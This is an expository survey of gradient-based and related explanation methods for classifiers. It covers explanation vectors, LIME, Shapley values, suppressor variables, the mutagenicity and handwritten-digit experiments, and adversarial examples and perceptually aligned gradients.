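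Whether this is a fault depends on what "all labels" means. If two classifiers agree on every possible input, their labels cannot distinguish them, and equal explanations are reasonable. A and B disagree on inputs such as (1, −1), but the data contain no such inputs. Baehrens and colleagues point out that the original classifier can label any number of extra points, so one could generate some off the diagonal and refit the mimic. This would reveal the difference, but it would require labelling inputs that may never occur. In their own examples, they placed the bumps on the training points.

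Explaining one classifier with another was an older idea. Drobnič, Križman and Korenjak (1992), in *Explanation of Neural Network Classification*, used a decision tree to explain how a neural network classified new examples. They chose a tree because people could read it. The Parzen mimic is hardly more readable than the classifier it copies, and is useful only because it can be differentiated.

The best-known later method of this kind is LIME, which Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin published in 2016. It builds a new mimic for every decision by generating variations of the input, running the classifier on them, and fitting a simple model to the outputs, usually a linear model with few features. Variations closer to the original input get more weight, and the simple model's coefficients are the explanation. If LIME varies the two coordinates independently, it also samples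 points off the diagonal, so it can distinguish A from B. But the user still has to choose how quickly the weights fall with distance, much like choosing σ.

### Leaving features out

The main alternative at the time was to omit features and see how the prediction changed. Baehrens and colleagues discuss two such methods from 2008, one by Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Igor Kononenko and the other by Erik Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Both explained single decisions of nearest-neighbour classifiers, support vector machines and neural networks. They measured the change in prediction, for example, as the difference between the probabilities before and after the omission.

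Comparing predictions with and without a feature measures the feature's contribution, not the classifier's sensitivity to it, so it requires deciding what "without the feature" means. One can retrain the classifier on the remaining features, but that compares two different classifiers. One can also keep the classifier and either replace the feature with a neutral value or average the predictions over its possible values.

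Removing one feature at a time fails when two features are redundant. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, illustrate this with the expression "1 OR 1", which is true if at least one input is 1. If either input is omitted and its value is unknown, the result is still certain to be 1 because of the other, so the method rates both as irrelevant.

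They avoided this by considering every subset of features. With both inputs unknown and all four combinations equally likely, the chance that the result is 1 is 3/4. Learning either input raises it to 1 and learning the other adds nothing, so the input learned first gets the whole increase of 1/4. Averaging over both orders gives each input 1/8, and the two contributions add up to the total change.

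This average is the Shapley value from game theory, a rule for dividing a joint gain among players. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, from 16 for the four iris measurements to more than a million for 20 features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko therefore approximated the average by sampling. They also avoided retraining the classifier. Their definition gives every combination of feature values the same weight, including combinations that may never occur. The book chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions* credits them with the idea of using Shapley values to explain single predictions. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) extended their approach to connect it with other explanation methods.

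Baehrens and colleagues named two advantages of gradients over these methods. Gradients handle continuous features without first dividing them into categories, and they allow changes in any direction, including changes to several features at once. The first is a real advantage for continuous features, but omitting a yes-or-no feature is arguably more natural than changing it by an infinitely small amount.

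The other advantage is smaller than it sounds, because a gradient approximates the effect of changing two features together as the sum of their separate effects. It therefore can't show that one feature makes up for the other. A smooth version of OR is a + b − ab, which equals 1 when a and b are both 1. Its derivatives, 1 − b and 1 − a, are both zero at that point, so the gradient fails in the same way as omitting one input at a time. Lowering one input to 0.9 leaves the output at 1, while lowering both to 0.9 reduces it to 0.99. This difference comes from the product ab, which a first-order approximation at that point misses.

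### Earlier explanations of single decisions

Besides the two methods from 2008, the related work section by Baehrens and colleagues contains other exceptions to their claim that only decision trees could explain single decisions. In 1992, Henri Suermondt measured how much the conclusion of a Bayesian belief network changed when he left out one piece of evidence. In 2007, Vincent Lemaire and Raphaël Féraud varied one input of a classifier at a time for individual cases.

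Štrumbelj and Kononenko, whose paper appeared in the same journal five months earlier, also list explanations for particular types of classifier. One is for naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent given the class. On a logarithmic scale, its prediction is a sum with one term per feature, so each term is that feature's contribution. In their example, the classifier gives a passenger on the Titanic a 67% chance of survival, compared with 32% for passengers overall. The increase comes entirely from her being a woman, while travelling third class and being an adult lower her chance.

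None of these methods used gradients, but there was a close precedent for using them. *Neural Nets Tell Why*, by Klimasauskas, described how to explain a neural network's current output by slightly changing each input. The article appeared in *Frontiers of Biocomputing* (1991), the April issue of a programming magazine. The method runs the network twice for each input, once with a small amount added to its original value and once with the same amount subtracted, and divides the difference between the outputs by the total change in the input. This is the standard numerical approximation of a derivative, and repeating it for every input gives a sensitivity map of that one decision.

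His illustration was a network that decides on credit applications and rejects any with an output below 0.5. An applicant has an output of 0.3:

| Change | New output | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Income up 10% | 0.60 | +0.30 |
| Income down 10% | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| Expenses up 10% | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Expenses down 10% | 0.40 | +0.10 |
| Owning instead of renting | 0.31 | +0.01 |

The main reason for the rejection is low income. According to the formula, the output changes by 0.0225 for each percent of income, and by 0.0075 in the opposite direction for each percent of expenses. Klimasauskas stressed that these numbers apply only to this applicant, and that owning a home might matter most for someone else. He also warned that an input with no effect here may have a large effect in combination with other values. Since the formula averages the upward and downward changes, its result doesn't show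 that raising this applicant's income has twice the effect of lowering it. He suggested reporting the two directions separately.

He also noticed problems that later authors had to deal with. His demonstration network's output was sensitive to its inputs mainly near the boundaries, so he proposed increasing the step until the output changed noticeably. At each boundary in his training data, only one input should have mattered, but the network was somewhat sensitive to all of them. He attributed this to the lumpy boundaries that such networks learn. The sensitivities therefore described the network correctly but the data less well.

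The same idea appears in the patent *Neural network having expert system functionality*, which describes changing a patient's symptom to see whether the network's diagnosis changes. So the claim about decision trees was wrong even for sensitivity analysis. It was still Baehrens and colleagues who defined the explanation as the gradient of a class probability and extended it to classifiers that have no such gradient. They also tested their vectors on thousands of real molecules, whereas Klimasauskas had only an invented credit application and a network with three inputs, one of them deliberately close to random.

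## Mutagenic molecules and the test against known chemistry

A compound that causes mutations in DNA is unlikely to become a drug, so chemists check for this early. The standard check is the Ames test, which uses bacteria that can't grow without a particular nutrient. A compound counts as mutagenic if it makes enough of them mutate back into a form that no longer needs the nutrient. For their main evaluation, Baehrens and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the result of this test. They then compared its explanation vectors with what chemists already knew about which parts of a molecule cause mutations.

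### Ranks of known toxicophores

They had Ames results for 6,512 compounds and described each compound by 142 numbers, each counting how often a particular substructure, such as a nitro group, occurs in the molecule. They trained a Gaussian process classifier on 2,000 compounds, half of them mutagenic, and tested it on the other 4,512. The area under the curve was 84%, the chance that a randomly chosen mutagenic compound gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-mutagenic one. The labels contain errors too. *QMRF Mutagenicity Salmonella typhimurium strains ANN* (2019), a report on another mutagenicity model, gives an average error of 15% between laboratories for Ames tests.

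For every test compound, Baehrens and colleagues computed the gradient of the predicted probability that it was mutagenic. They compared the gradients with a 2005 list by Jeroen Kazius, Ross McGuire and Roberta Bursi of toxicophores, which are substructures that cause mutations, and detoxicophores, which make certain toxicophores harmless. The 142 counts included ten of the specific toxicophores and five detoxicophores. Nine of the ten toxicophores had mostly positive gradients, and all five detoxicophores had mostly negative ones.

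Baehrens and colleagues also averaged the gradient for each substructure over the test compounds and ranked the averages from the most positive to the most negative:

| | Mean rank | Best possible | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine toxicophores | 19 | 5 | 71.5 |
| Aromatic nitrosamine (the tenth) | 81 | 1 | 71.5 |
| Five detoxicophores | 138 | 140 | 71.5 |

Few compounds contained an aromatic nitrosamine group, and the training set included too few of them for the classifier to learn the group's effect. The small gradients for this group therefore reflected the classifier accurately, even though they did not match the known chemistry. The overall results held on ten other random splits of the data.

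The paper concludes that chemists could have discovered the toxicophores and detoxicophores from the gradients. That is convincing for the detoxicophores but goes too far for the toxicophores. If nine different ranks average 19, the largest rank number is at least 23, so at least 14 of the top 23 substructures weren't on the list. Some of these may be real toxicophores, and others may only occur in the same molecules as toxicophores. A chemist without the list couldn't have told them apart. The list also isn't fully independent evidence, because Kazius and colleagues had derived it from Ames results too.

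The test supports the claims that the classifier learned real chemistry from the counts and that its gradients recovered much of that chemistry with the right signs. It doesn't show that gradients were necessary to recover it. Correlating each count with the Ames results might have produced a similar ranking without any classifier, but the paper doesn't make that comparison.

### Epoxides in steroids

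The steroid result is a better argument for local explanations. Steroids are molecules with four fused carbon rings, such as cholesterol and many hormones. An epoxide, a small ring of two carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, tends to make a molecule mutagenic, but in 1983 Hansruedi Glatt, Reinhard Jung and Franz Oesch described steroids as an exception. The gradients were consistent with this, since the epoxide entry was positive for almost all non-steroids that contained an epoxide and slightly below zero for almost all steroids that contained one.

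An average over all compounds would hide this exception. Suppose 100 of the 4,512 test compounds were steroids with an epoxide entry of −0.01, and all the others had an entry of 0.10. The average would be 0.098, and a chemist working on a steroid would conclude that removing its epoxide should help.

The size of these gradients is weaker evidence than their sign. Explanation vectors are short where the classifier is confident, so small entries for steroids could just mean that it was confident about steroids, but confidence would not change their sign. Baehrens and colleagues also found that another toxicophore, aliphatic nitrosamine, seemed to have less effect in steroids, which they believed no one had reported before. They were right to call this only a possibility, since the evidence is smaller gradients rather than a change of sign.

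The researchers had also singled out steroids before training, by balancing mutagenic and harmless steroids in both sets. The gradients confirmed an exception in a group the researchers already had in mind. Finding an unknown group would require an extra step, such as clustering the gradients, as in the checkerboard experiment.

### Averages and whole numbers

The rankings are based on averages of local gradients, so they are a much easier test to pass than a check of individual explanations. Suppose the gradient for some toxicophore has the right sign in 60% of compounds and the wrong sign in 40%, always with the same size. The average still has the right sign and a fifth of that size, which could be enough for a high rank. But a chemist who relied on the gradient for a single compound would be misled 40% of the time.

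Baehrens and colleagues also published histograms of the individual gradients, which show that most had the expected sign. This is better evidence, although the steroids show that the expected sign isn't always correct for a given compound. A direct test would check whether the gradient predicts the difference in measured Ames results between pairs of compounds that differ by one substructure.

The other difficulty is that substructure counts are whole numbers. A molecule can have no epoxides or one, but not 0.01, so the smallest change a chemist can make is one whole group, not the tiny step that a gradient describes.

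Normalisation makes this gap larger for rare substructures. If 1% of compounds contain one copy of a substructure and the rest contain none, the standard deviation of the count is about 0.1, so adding one copy is a step of about ten normalised units. In the two-input classifier, the gradient was already off by a factor of two for a step of one unit.

Two invented examples show what can go wrong:

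- The score is 10(n − 0.5), where n is the number of copies, and a sigmoid turns it into a probability. The probability rises from 0.007 with no copies to 0.993 with one copy. But the slope at n = 0 is only 0.07 per copy, so the gradient predicts a rise of 0.07 instead of 0.99.
- The probability is 0.5 + 0.1 sin(2πn). It is 0.5 for every whole number of copies, so adding a copy never changes it. The gradient at each whole number is 0.63.

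A smooth Gaussian process is unlikely to oscillate as in the second example, but the data can't rule it out, because no compound has a fractional count. The obvious remedy is to add one to the count, run the classifier again and take the difference between the two probabilities. This takes little computation with 142 features, but it still assumes that the other counts stay the same. Attaching a group to a real molecule can change several overlapping counts at once.

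### A parallel study with a finite step

Lars Carlsson, Ernst Ahlberg Helgee and Scott Boyer had much the same idea at about the same time, and published it in 2009 with Ames data. Ahlberg Helgee's doctoral thesis, *Improving Drug Discovery Decision Making using Machine Learning and Graph Theory* (2010), describes the method, which uses only the largest component of the gradient for each compound. Each feature is a signature, which describes an atom and its neighbours up to a fixed distance, so a program can highlight the most influential signature on a drawing of the molecule.

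The method also had to work for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. A forest's output changes only in jumps, like the vote of nearest neighbours, so it has no useful gradient. Carlsson and his co-authors instead raised and lowered each feature by a finite step, as Klimasauskas had, and smoothed the result over neighbouring points. For substructure counts, a step of one would be natural, but the count cannot be lowered for a compound that lacks the substructure.

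They also tested individual explanations on artificial data. For one of their functions, cos(x₂)/(1 + x₁²), no single ranking of the inputs is correct everywhere. Small changes affect the output only through x₁ at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, and only through x₂ at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1. With 800 training points, random forests and support vector machines identified the more influential input at almost all of the 100 test points, while a linear method chose x₂ at every point. The correct answer for a compound in the Ames data is unknown, so they again compared the explanations with the toxicophores of Kazius and colleagues. Ahlberg Helgee considered the largest components relevant.

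In a follow-up study, the same group wrote a program that cut out the most influential substructure and generated replacements for it. For one nitrosamine compound, it produced 2,700 new molecules, and the model predicted that 1,900 of them would be harmless. These predictions are weak evidence that the molecules are harmless, because the same kind of model had chosen the substructure to replace. Of 303 compounds that were mutagenic in the Ames test, the models classified 40% as harmless.

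### Inputs that only cancel noise

Baehrens and colleagues compared gradients with known chemistry, but a gradient explains only the model. Their linear kernel on the triangle data showed this. The score is linear, so its derivatives with respect to the two coordinates have the same ratio everywhere, and the explanations can't show that one side of the triangle depends on the horizontal coordinate and another on the vertical one.

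A user would notice this failure, because a linear classifier makes many errors on those data. But Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) showed in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* that even the best possible classifier can have a gradient that does not describe the world.

Their simplest example has a signal s, such as the brain's response to a task, and a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. There are two measurements:

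x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d.

Suppose s and d are independent and each have variance 1. The difference x₁ − x₂ equals s exactly, so no readout can be better. Its gradient is (1, −1), which makes the two measurements look equally important, even though x₂ contains only the disturbance and by itself gives no information about s. Like b in the earlier sensor example, x₂ is a suppressor.

In a second example, two classes differ in the average of x₁ but not in x₂, and the noise in the two measurements is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the suppressor, x₂, twice the weight of x₁. With the means and covariances that Haufe and colleagues chose, using x₂ reduces the error rate from about 7% to about 1%. A well-trained classifier can therefore give a large weight to an input that is uninformative on its own.

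The same thing could happen with substructure counts. Suppose one feature counts all nitro groups, another counts only those not attached to an aromatic ring, and only the attached ones cause mutations. The best score subtracts the second count from the first, so the second feature has a negative gradient and looks like a detoxicophore. But adding a nitro group to a molecule somewhere other than an aromatic ring raises both counts by one, so the score stays the same.

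### From weights to patterns

For linear models, Haufe and colleagues proposed to multiply the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs. In the first example, x₁ has a variance of 2, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1:

- first entry: 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1
- second entry: 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0

The result, (1, 0), correctly shows that only x₁ contains the signal. (The full formula also divides by the variance of the readout, which is 1 here.) Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter and the corrected vector an activation pattern. The filter extracts the signal from the measurements, and the pattern shows where the signal appears in them. A good filter is enough for a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate, but a surgeon deciding where to cut needs the pattern.

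They compared the two in a simulation with 64 channels, in which a strong disturbance partly overlapped with a weak signal. The weights of an ordinary logistic regression correlated at only 0.44 with the true pattern of the signal. Penalising large weights raised the correlation to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on the penalty. The corrected patterns reached 0.96 to 0.99. All the filters had large weights in a corner with no signal, and these weights were stable enough across repetitions to pass a significance test.

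The correction also has a serious drawback for someone who wants to know why a classifier made a particular decision, because the pattern doesn't describe which inputs the classifier uses. If we add a third measurement, x₃ = s + e, where e is independent noise, and keep the readout x₁ − x₂, the pattern becomes (1, 0, 1), although changing x₃ has no effect on the output. For a classifier fitted by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance of each input with the class, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. One can calculate these covariances without training a classifier.

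### Patterns inside networks

Haufe and colleagues expected exact formulas for nonlinear models only in special cases. *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017), by Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues, extended the idea to deep networks. Many of these consist of units that output a weighted sum of their inputs, or zero if the sum is negative, so each unit is linear while it is active.

The paper's starting point is that the weights of a linear model depend mainly on the disturbance, which it calls the distractor. To see this, keep x₁ = s + d and vary how the disturbance enters x₂:

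| x₂ | Weights that recover s | Pattern of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5d | (1, −2) | (1, 0) |
| d | (1, −1) | (1, 0) |
| 2d | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0) |
| −d | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

The signal is the same in all four rows, but the weight of x₂ varies in size and even in sign.

Kindermans and colleagues proposed two methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution. PatternNet estimates a pattern for every unit from the covariance between the unit's inputs and output, then uses these patterns in place of the weights in the backward pass that normally computes the gradient. PatternAttribution multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the pattern. As *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains, this scales down the weights that mainly cancel the distractor. In the two-measurement example, the weights (1, −1) become (1, 0).

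PatternNet can give different explanations for networks that compute the same function, because it defines the signal separately for each unit, relative to that unit's own output. Suppose a network first copies x₁ and x₂ into two hidden units and then subtracts the second from the first, so that it still computes x₁ − x₂. The last unit has the pattern (1, 0), so PatternNet propagates the signal back through only the first hidden unit. That unit has the pattern (1, 0.5), because x₂ is correlated with x₁. PatternNet therefore now gives x₂ half as much weight as x₁. PatternAttribution avoids the problem here because the first hidden unit has a weight of zero for x₂.

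### Whether a map should show a suppressor

Rick Wilming and colleagues, including Haufe, extended the criticism from weights to explanation methods in general. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* uses a benchmark that counts a feature as important only if it statistically depends on the class. Many popular methods did poorly on it when the data contained suppressors. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* followed with exact formulas for a problem with two inputs, so its result doesn't depend on how well a model was trained.

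Methods that don't use gradients can have the same problem. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one input across cases and measures how much the error grows. For the readout x₁ − x₂, shuffling x₁ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 4, and shuffling x₂ raises it to 2. The suppressor x₂ therefore gets half as much importance as x₁, which contains the signal. Measuring each input's contribution to the output doesn't solve the problem. If s is 1 and d is 5, then x₁ is 6 and x₂ is 5, and with a baseline of zero their contributions are 6 and −5.

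One possible remedy is whitening, which removes the correlations between the inputs before training. Weights and patterns are proportional when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. *The effect of whitening on explanation performance* (2026) tests whether this reduces the influence of suppressors. In the example, a standard form of whitening turns the two measurements into (2s + d)/√5 and (−s + 2d)/√5. The readout's weights for these, 0.89 and −0.45, equal their covariances with s. The conflict disappears, but only because both new inputs now contain some of the signal. The map no longer refers to the original measurements.

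The obvious reply to this criticism is that the classifier does use x₂, so a faithful explanation should show it. If the second sensor fails and always outputs 0, the readout becomes s + d, and its error is as large as the signal. An engineer who had seen only the pattern (1, 0) might have thought the second sensor was unnecessary.

The variable x₂ is uninformative about s on its own but informative together with x₁. If x₁ is 2 and x₂ is unknown, the best linear estimate of s is 1. If x₂ is then found to be 0, s must be 2, and if x₂ is 2, s must be 0. *cc-Shapley* (2026) connects this to collider bias, in which two independent causes become related once their common result is known. It criticises attributions that ignore this effect, but also stresses that such interplay between variables is vital to a model's performance.

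A definition of importance that considers each input separately also has trouble with inputs that are informative only in combination. In the artificial brain example by Rasmussen and colleagues, two regions together determined the brain state but neither was informative alone, so neither would be important by the benchmark's definition. *Scrutinizing XAI* leaves nonlinear problems of this kind to future work.

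The reply is strongest when the question is about the classifier, but even debugging often requires more than an answer to that question. Suppose a map highlights the lighting in the background of an image. The network may have learned a shortcut, because most training images of one class had that lighting, or it may be usefully correcting the object's brightness for the lighting. Removing the lighting information would help in the first case and do harm in the second. *Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions alone can't distinguish shortcuts from suppressors. It also reports that the attributions in its experiments depended far more on low-level image properties than on suppressors. Those properties were independent of the model, so appealing to faithfulness to the model doesn't answer this finding.

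In 2024, Haufe and colleagues pointed out the further risk that an expert who checks a classifier against prior knowledge may not expect a suppressor in the map, and could reject a good classifier because of it. Sarpong and Commey see failures like this as cases of using a method to answer a question it wasn't designed for. This fairly describes the suppressor problem, and it makes the user responsible for knowing which question the map can be used to answer. With a linear classifier, one can show both the weights and the pattern, and an input with a large weight but a pattern entry near zero is then easy to recognise as a suppressor. The Gaussian process in the mutagenicity study has no equally simple correction, so a chemist would have to check separately whether a highlighted substructure is itself related to mutagenicity.

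## Handwritten digits moved along their gradients

Baehrens and colleagues changed scanned images of handwritten digits step by step, moving each image along its explanation vector, and looked at the results. These results are easy to check because anyone can see whether a two has turned into an eight, whereas a chemist needs a laboratory to find out whether an edit suggested by a gradient works.

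The images have 16 × 16 grey pixels, so each one is a list of 256 numbers. Baehrens and colleagues trained a support vector machine to tell twos from eights using 47 twos and 53 eights. It misclassified none of these 100 digits and five of 100 test digits. Since the machine outputs no class probability, they fitted a Parzen mimic with a width of 10.25, whose labels differed from the machine's on 2% of the test digits.

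They calculated each explanation vector only once, then moved the digit along it in equal steps. Many twos gained the missing strokes of an eight, and some also lost ink that only a two would have. Some eights never became twos, probably because they lay well inside the cloud of eights, according to the paper. The vectors for test digits were less pronounced but showed similar tendencies.

Baehrens and colleagues concluded that the vectors show how to edit a digit to change its label, and that this helps explain the support vector machine's decisions. But they judged the edited digits by eye and didn't report how the machine classified them.

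### Where the pen strokes come from

Since the mimic's explanation vector is a difference between two weighted means, the vector for a two is an average eight minus an average two, with more weight on training digits that resemble the one to explain. Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Part of the image | Ink in the average eight | Ink in the average two | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left side of the upper loop | 0.9 | 0.2 | +0.7 |
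| Tail at the bottom right | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.7 |
| Corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An average of real digits looks like a blurred digit, so the difference looks like strokes to add and strokes to erase. The averages here were probably very broad. Two images are 10.25 apart if their pixels differ by about 0.64 each. If the pixel values run from −1 to 1, as is usual for these digits, 0.64 is about a third of the range, and most of the 100 training digits would have a noticeable weight.

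One of the training "twos" is a dash that got into the data by mistake. Baehrens and colleagues remark that even its vector shows nicely which parts to add and which to remove. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a blank image would also get a vector made of pen strokes. The input affects the vector's direction only through the weights in the two averages.

The formula also suggests why some edits left a mess. Moving an eight x by the full difference between the averages gives

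x + (m_two − m_eight) = m_two + (x − m_eight).

The result is an average two plus the difference between this eight and the average eight, so the two looks clean if the eight was typical and otherwise keeps the eight's peculiarities.

### The role of the support vector machine

The machine made no training errors, so the labels it gave the training digits were the true labels. The mimic consists of those digits and labels, so any other classifier with no training errors would have produced the same mimic at the same width, even a lookup table that had memorised the 100 digits.

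The machine can therefore influence the explanation only through the width and through its label for the digit being explained. The general method chooses the width by comparing the mimic with the classifier on test points, but for the digits the paper describes choosing it by cross-validation on the training data, where the machine's labels were again the true ones. The label determines whether the vector points from two to eight or from eight to two. The machine classified all the published examples correctly, so any other classifier that got them right would have given the same directions.

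The 2% disagreement is some evidence that the mimic resembled the machine. The machine got five test digits wrong and the mimic disagreed with it on two, so the mimic must have made at least three of the same mistakes. But those digits may have been so badly written that most classifiers would get them wrong, and matching labels are only weak evidence of matching gradients.

So the pictures show how twos differ from eights in the training data, but there is very little support for the claim that they explain this particular machine. Baehrens and colleagues could have tested this claim by simply running the machine on the edited digits. They could also have differentiated the machine's own score, although they had avoided this because such gradients can point the wrong way far from the data.

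### Golland's discriminative direction

The formula for that gradient had already appeared in *Discriminative Direction for Kernel Classifiers* (2001), where Golland asked how to make an input look more like the other class without introducing irrelevant changes. A support vector machine in effect maps its inputs into a space with more dimensions, where its decision boundary is flat. Only movement perpendicular to the boundary changes the score, so Golland treated movement parallel to it as irrelevant. Among small steps of equal length in the original space, the one in the discriminative direction causes the least irrelevant movement.

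For a Gaussian kernel, the kind used for the digits, this turns out to be the plain gradient of the score. It is proportional to

Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x),

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on the class of training example xᵢ. Each term is the difference between a training digit and the digit to explain, so this gradient would probably look like pen strokes too. Unlike the mimic's vector, it contains the weights αᵢ that the machine actually learned.

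With other kernels the two directions can differ. One example is the quadratic kernel (1 + u·v)² at the point (1, 0). If the gradient of the score is (1, 1) and the vector perpendicular to the boundary has length 1, Golland's method gives a direction of about (1, 2.4). The method favours the second coordinate because a step in the first causes more movement in the larger space for the same change in score.

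Golland applied the method to brain scans of people with schizophrenia and a control group. The inputs were points on the surface of the hippocampus, and the direction showed how to deform one group's shape towards the other's. The shapes differed mainly in the bulbous head of the hippocampus. Five examples near the classifier's boundary in each group gave almost the same deformation, with opposite signs for the two groups. Golland and colleagues continued this work in their 2005 study of anatomical shapes.

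The method limits changes that are irrelevant to the classifier, but it does not ensure that the input stays realistic. With a Gaussian kernel, it adds no safeguard beyond the gradient.

### Edits that nobody can see

Following gradients had a very different result in deep networks, which don't classify an image by comparing it with stored training images. Christian Szegedy and colleagues in 2013 and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues in 2014 described adversarial examples. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) summarises their finding that a change too small to see can significantly change a network's prediction.

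This is easier to understand with some arithmetic. Suppose an image has 150,000 inputs between 0 and 1, and the derivative of the class score is +0.01 or −0.01 for each. Changing every input by 0.01, less than three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, has these effects:

- If every change follows the sign of its derivative, the score changes by 150,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 15.
- If the signs are random, the typical change is only about 0.04, because most of the effects cancel.

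The first calculation assumes that the score is roughly linear over such a small step. A network can therefore be insensitive to random noise but still respond strongly to an equally faint pattern along its gradient.

Longer steps don't necessarily produce a recognisable object either. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton note in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (2019) that changing a picture's pixels to maximise a standard network's score for another class generally gives a grainy version of the original.

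Following a gradient can therefore change a classifier's output without turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) requires an explanatory edit to be plausible in practice and to flip the classifier's decision. Adversarial examples meet only the second condition. The digit experiment showed that some edits were plausible, but it did not test whether they flipped the decision of the classifier it was supposed to explain.

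The gradient still correctly describes how the network responds to a faint pattern that people can't see. The mistake is to assume that a person would label the edited image as the network does. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) investigates this difference by comparing the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class with the set that people would assign to it.

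### Directions along and away from real images

Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs occupy only a small part of the space of possible images. Researchers often picture this part as a curved surface with relatively few dimensions, called the data manifold. Small changes along the surface, such as tilting a digit, produce another realistic image, but small changes away from it don't.

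Suppose a classifier has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and x₂ is 0 in all real data. The score x₁ + 10x₂ is then exactly as accurate on real data as the score x₁, and so is a score with any other coefficient on x₂. But the gradient of x₁ + 10x₂ is (1, 10), which points almost entirely away from the data. At x₁ = 1, lowering x₂ from 0 by just 0.11 flips the decision.

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues proposed in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (2022) that gradient-based maps look more structured and explanatory the more they point along the manifold. To test this, they needed to know where the manifold was, so they used a generative network to make digit images from ten underlying numbers. They then measured what fraction of the gradient's length remained after projecting it onto the directions along the manifold. A random vector in this 1,024-pixel problem would keep, on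 average, about √(10/1,024), or 0.1, of its length.

The mean fraction was 0.31 for a standard network and 0.68 for an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training searches for the most harmful small change to each image and teaches the network to classify the changed image correctly. The improvement is large, but at 0.68, more than half of the squared length still points away from the manifold.

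In a user study, people compared two maps of the same digit and chose the one with the larger fraction as more structured 315 times and the other 143 times. For one image of a three, the part along the manifold had negative values where extra strokes would complete an eight, much like an explanation vector in the 2010 experiment.

High accuracy doesn't guarantee this alignment. Bordt and colleagues proved that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients along the manifold for about half of its inputs and perpendicular to it for the rest. In their digit network, alignment rose early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

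They also explained that alignment with the manifold isn't enough, because a random direction along it looks structured but has nothing to do with the network. An explanation must therefore depend on both the data and the model. The 2010 digit vectors illustrate the problem, since they look meaningful but hardly depend on the support vector machine.

### Gradients of robust networks

Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues first reported in 2019 that adversarially trained networks have gradients that make more sense to people. Kaur and colleagues found the same in networks made robust instead by randomised smoothing, which averages the network's decisions over noisy copies of the image. With both methods, maximising the score of another class produces an image that resembles that class. In this respect, editing along the gradient works for robust deep networks much as it did for the twos and eights.

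Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, explained this by off-manifold robustness, meaning that a network reacts less to changes away from the manifold than to changes along it. For very small noise u, the output changes by about g·u, where g is the gradient. The share of the average squared change that comes from noise away from the manifold is therefore

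‖g_off‖² / ‖g‖²,

where g_off is the part of the gradient that points away from it. So for small noise, having a gradient along the manifold and being robust away from it are the same property. In the example with x₁ and x₂, this share is 100/101, or 99%.

It is harder to explain why training for robustness should favour one direction over another, since the methods try to reduce sensitivity in all directions. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the network needs some sensitivity along the manifold to tell the classes apart, but can give up its sensitivity in other directions without losing accuracy on real data. The classifier in the example can reduce the 10 to 0 without making more mistakes, but not the 1. They acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof for this part of the argument.

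Their experiments suggest that more robustness is not always better. They compared networks' gradients with those of a diffusion model, a network trained to generate images. With little robust training, the networks' gradients looked noisy. The gradients were most similar to the diffusion model's at an intermediate level of robust training. Beyond that level, they became less similar again as the network also lost sensitivity along the manifold and its accuracy dropped.

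They go further and state that the gradient of the best possible classifier highlights only the informative parts of an image, such as the animal, and ignores an unrelated background. This seems to require the extra assumption that the background can't help cancel noise in the informative part. If it can, the background is a suppressor variable, and suppressor variables can appear even in the gradient of an ideal classifier.

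### Better-looking gradients and faithfulness

A network's gradient exactly describes how the output responds to infinitely small changes in the input, whether the map looks noisy or shows a recognizable object. Adversarial training produces a different network, so a cleaner map from the new network doesn't explain the old one. The new network's gradient could still be more faithful to that network in another sense, by predicting the effect of larger changes more accurately.

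In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured both the appearance and the faithfulness of gradient maps. They asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate the maps on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating for whether a map gave enough information to understand the decision rose from 2.08 for standard networks to 2.99 for adversarially trained ones. The average rating for trust in the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08.

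To measure faithfulness, they removed the pixels that the map ranked highest and recorded how quickly the predictions deteriorated. A higher score means that the map found pixels that mattered more to the network:

| Images | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, adversarial | Removal score, standard | Removal score, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (FMNIST) | 89.9% | 79.9% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
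| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 90.9% | 80.5% | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 96.3% | 70.8% | 0.13 | 0.13 |

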